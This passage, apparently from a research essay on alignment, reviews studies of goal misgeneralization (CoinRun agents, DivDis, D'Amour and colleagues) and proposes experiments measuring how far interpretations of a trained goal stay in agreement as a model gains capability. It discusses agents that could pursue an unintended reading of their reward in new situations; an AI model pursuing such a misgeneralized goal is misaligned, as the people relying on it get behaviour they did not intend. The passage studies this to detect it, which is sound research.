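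*CoinRun* (2023) reports on an agent built on Armstrong's ideas. The agent trained in levels where the coin was always on the right, then kept learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved. It generalised correctly and went for the coin. The agent could learn from the new levels that the coin and the wall were separate things, but not which one earned the reward. Some built-in preference must therefore have favoured the coin, and it might not favour the right interpretation in another game.

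### An experiment that would measure the region

The studies differ in what they change and what they hold fixed:

| Study | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues; Peng and colleagues | The researchers' description gets finer | The network and the kind of input |
| Huh and colleagues; Gröger and colleagues; You and colleagues | The models range from weak to strong | The pictures and captions |
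| Koepke and colleagues | The collection of items gets denser | The models, in the main comparison |
| D'Amour and colleagues; *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | The inputs become unfamiliar | Each trained model |
| *Diversify and Disambiguate*; *CoinRun* | The inputs become unfamiliar and the system learns from them | The original labels or rewards |

The studies in the second row come closest to tracking capability as it rises, but they measure whether models represent the same things as similar, not whether interpretations of a goal agree. Those in the last row deal with interpretations, and their systems may well learn new distinctions from the unlabelled examples, but the studies don't measure how much agreement remains after each new distinction. No study in the table shows how easily our values extend to new situations, which Armstrong told Filan in 2022 is far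 more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

A direct test could use saved copies of one language model from different points in its training. Later copies encode more knowledge, but all copies have the same number of internal dimensions, which avoids one of the distortions that Gröger and colleagues found. Researchers would write short descriptions of patients and label only familiar ones, such as an awake patient in pain. They would also write a large set of unlabelled cases in which the usual signs of comfort don't occur together, and use the same set for every copy.

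They would then train many simple classifiers on each copy's internal activity. Every classifier would have to fit the labels and, as in DivDis, differ from the others as much as possible on the other cases. A fixed limit on the classifiers' complexity would exclude absurd readings. The share of cases on which the classifiers still agreed would estimate the size of the agreement region for that copy.

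The researchers would also need to know when each distinction appeared. With separate labels for sedation, they could check whether a copy's activity distinguishes sedated patients from awake ones. If the contraction argument is right, agreement about sedated patients should fall once the model can make that distinction, while agreement about other patients should stay about the same. If agreement about sedated patients held steady or rose, the model might have developed a single concept that fits the labels much more simply than its rivals, as Armstrong hoped, or the classifiers might all be falling back on a constant answer. The researchers could detect a constant answer by checking whether the classifiers still respond to changes in the description.

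The same test is worth running on a concept such as temperature, which should keep most of its agreement if the theory of natural latents is roughly right. Another version could add new labels at each stage to measure how many are needed to restore the lost agreement.

Classifiers of this kind show which interpretations of the goal a model could support, but not which one it would pursue. To test that, the researchers could train several agents from each saved copy, rewarding them only on the familiar patients and varying only the random starting point, and then compare what they do in a simulated ward. A less demanding experiment could use CoinRun. A group of agents could start with vision so blurred that a coin beside a wall looks the same as the wall alone, and learn that reaching the blur earns a reward. The researchers could then sharpen their vision in steps, without further reward,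 and record at each step how often the agents run to the same place.
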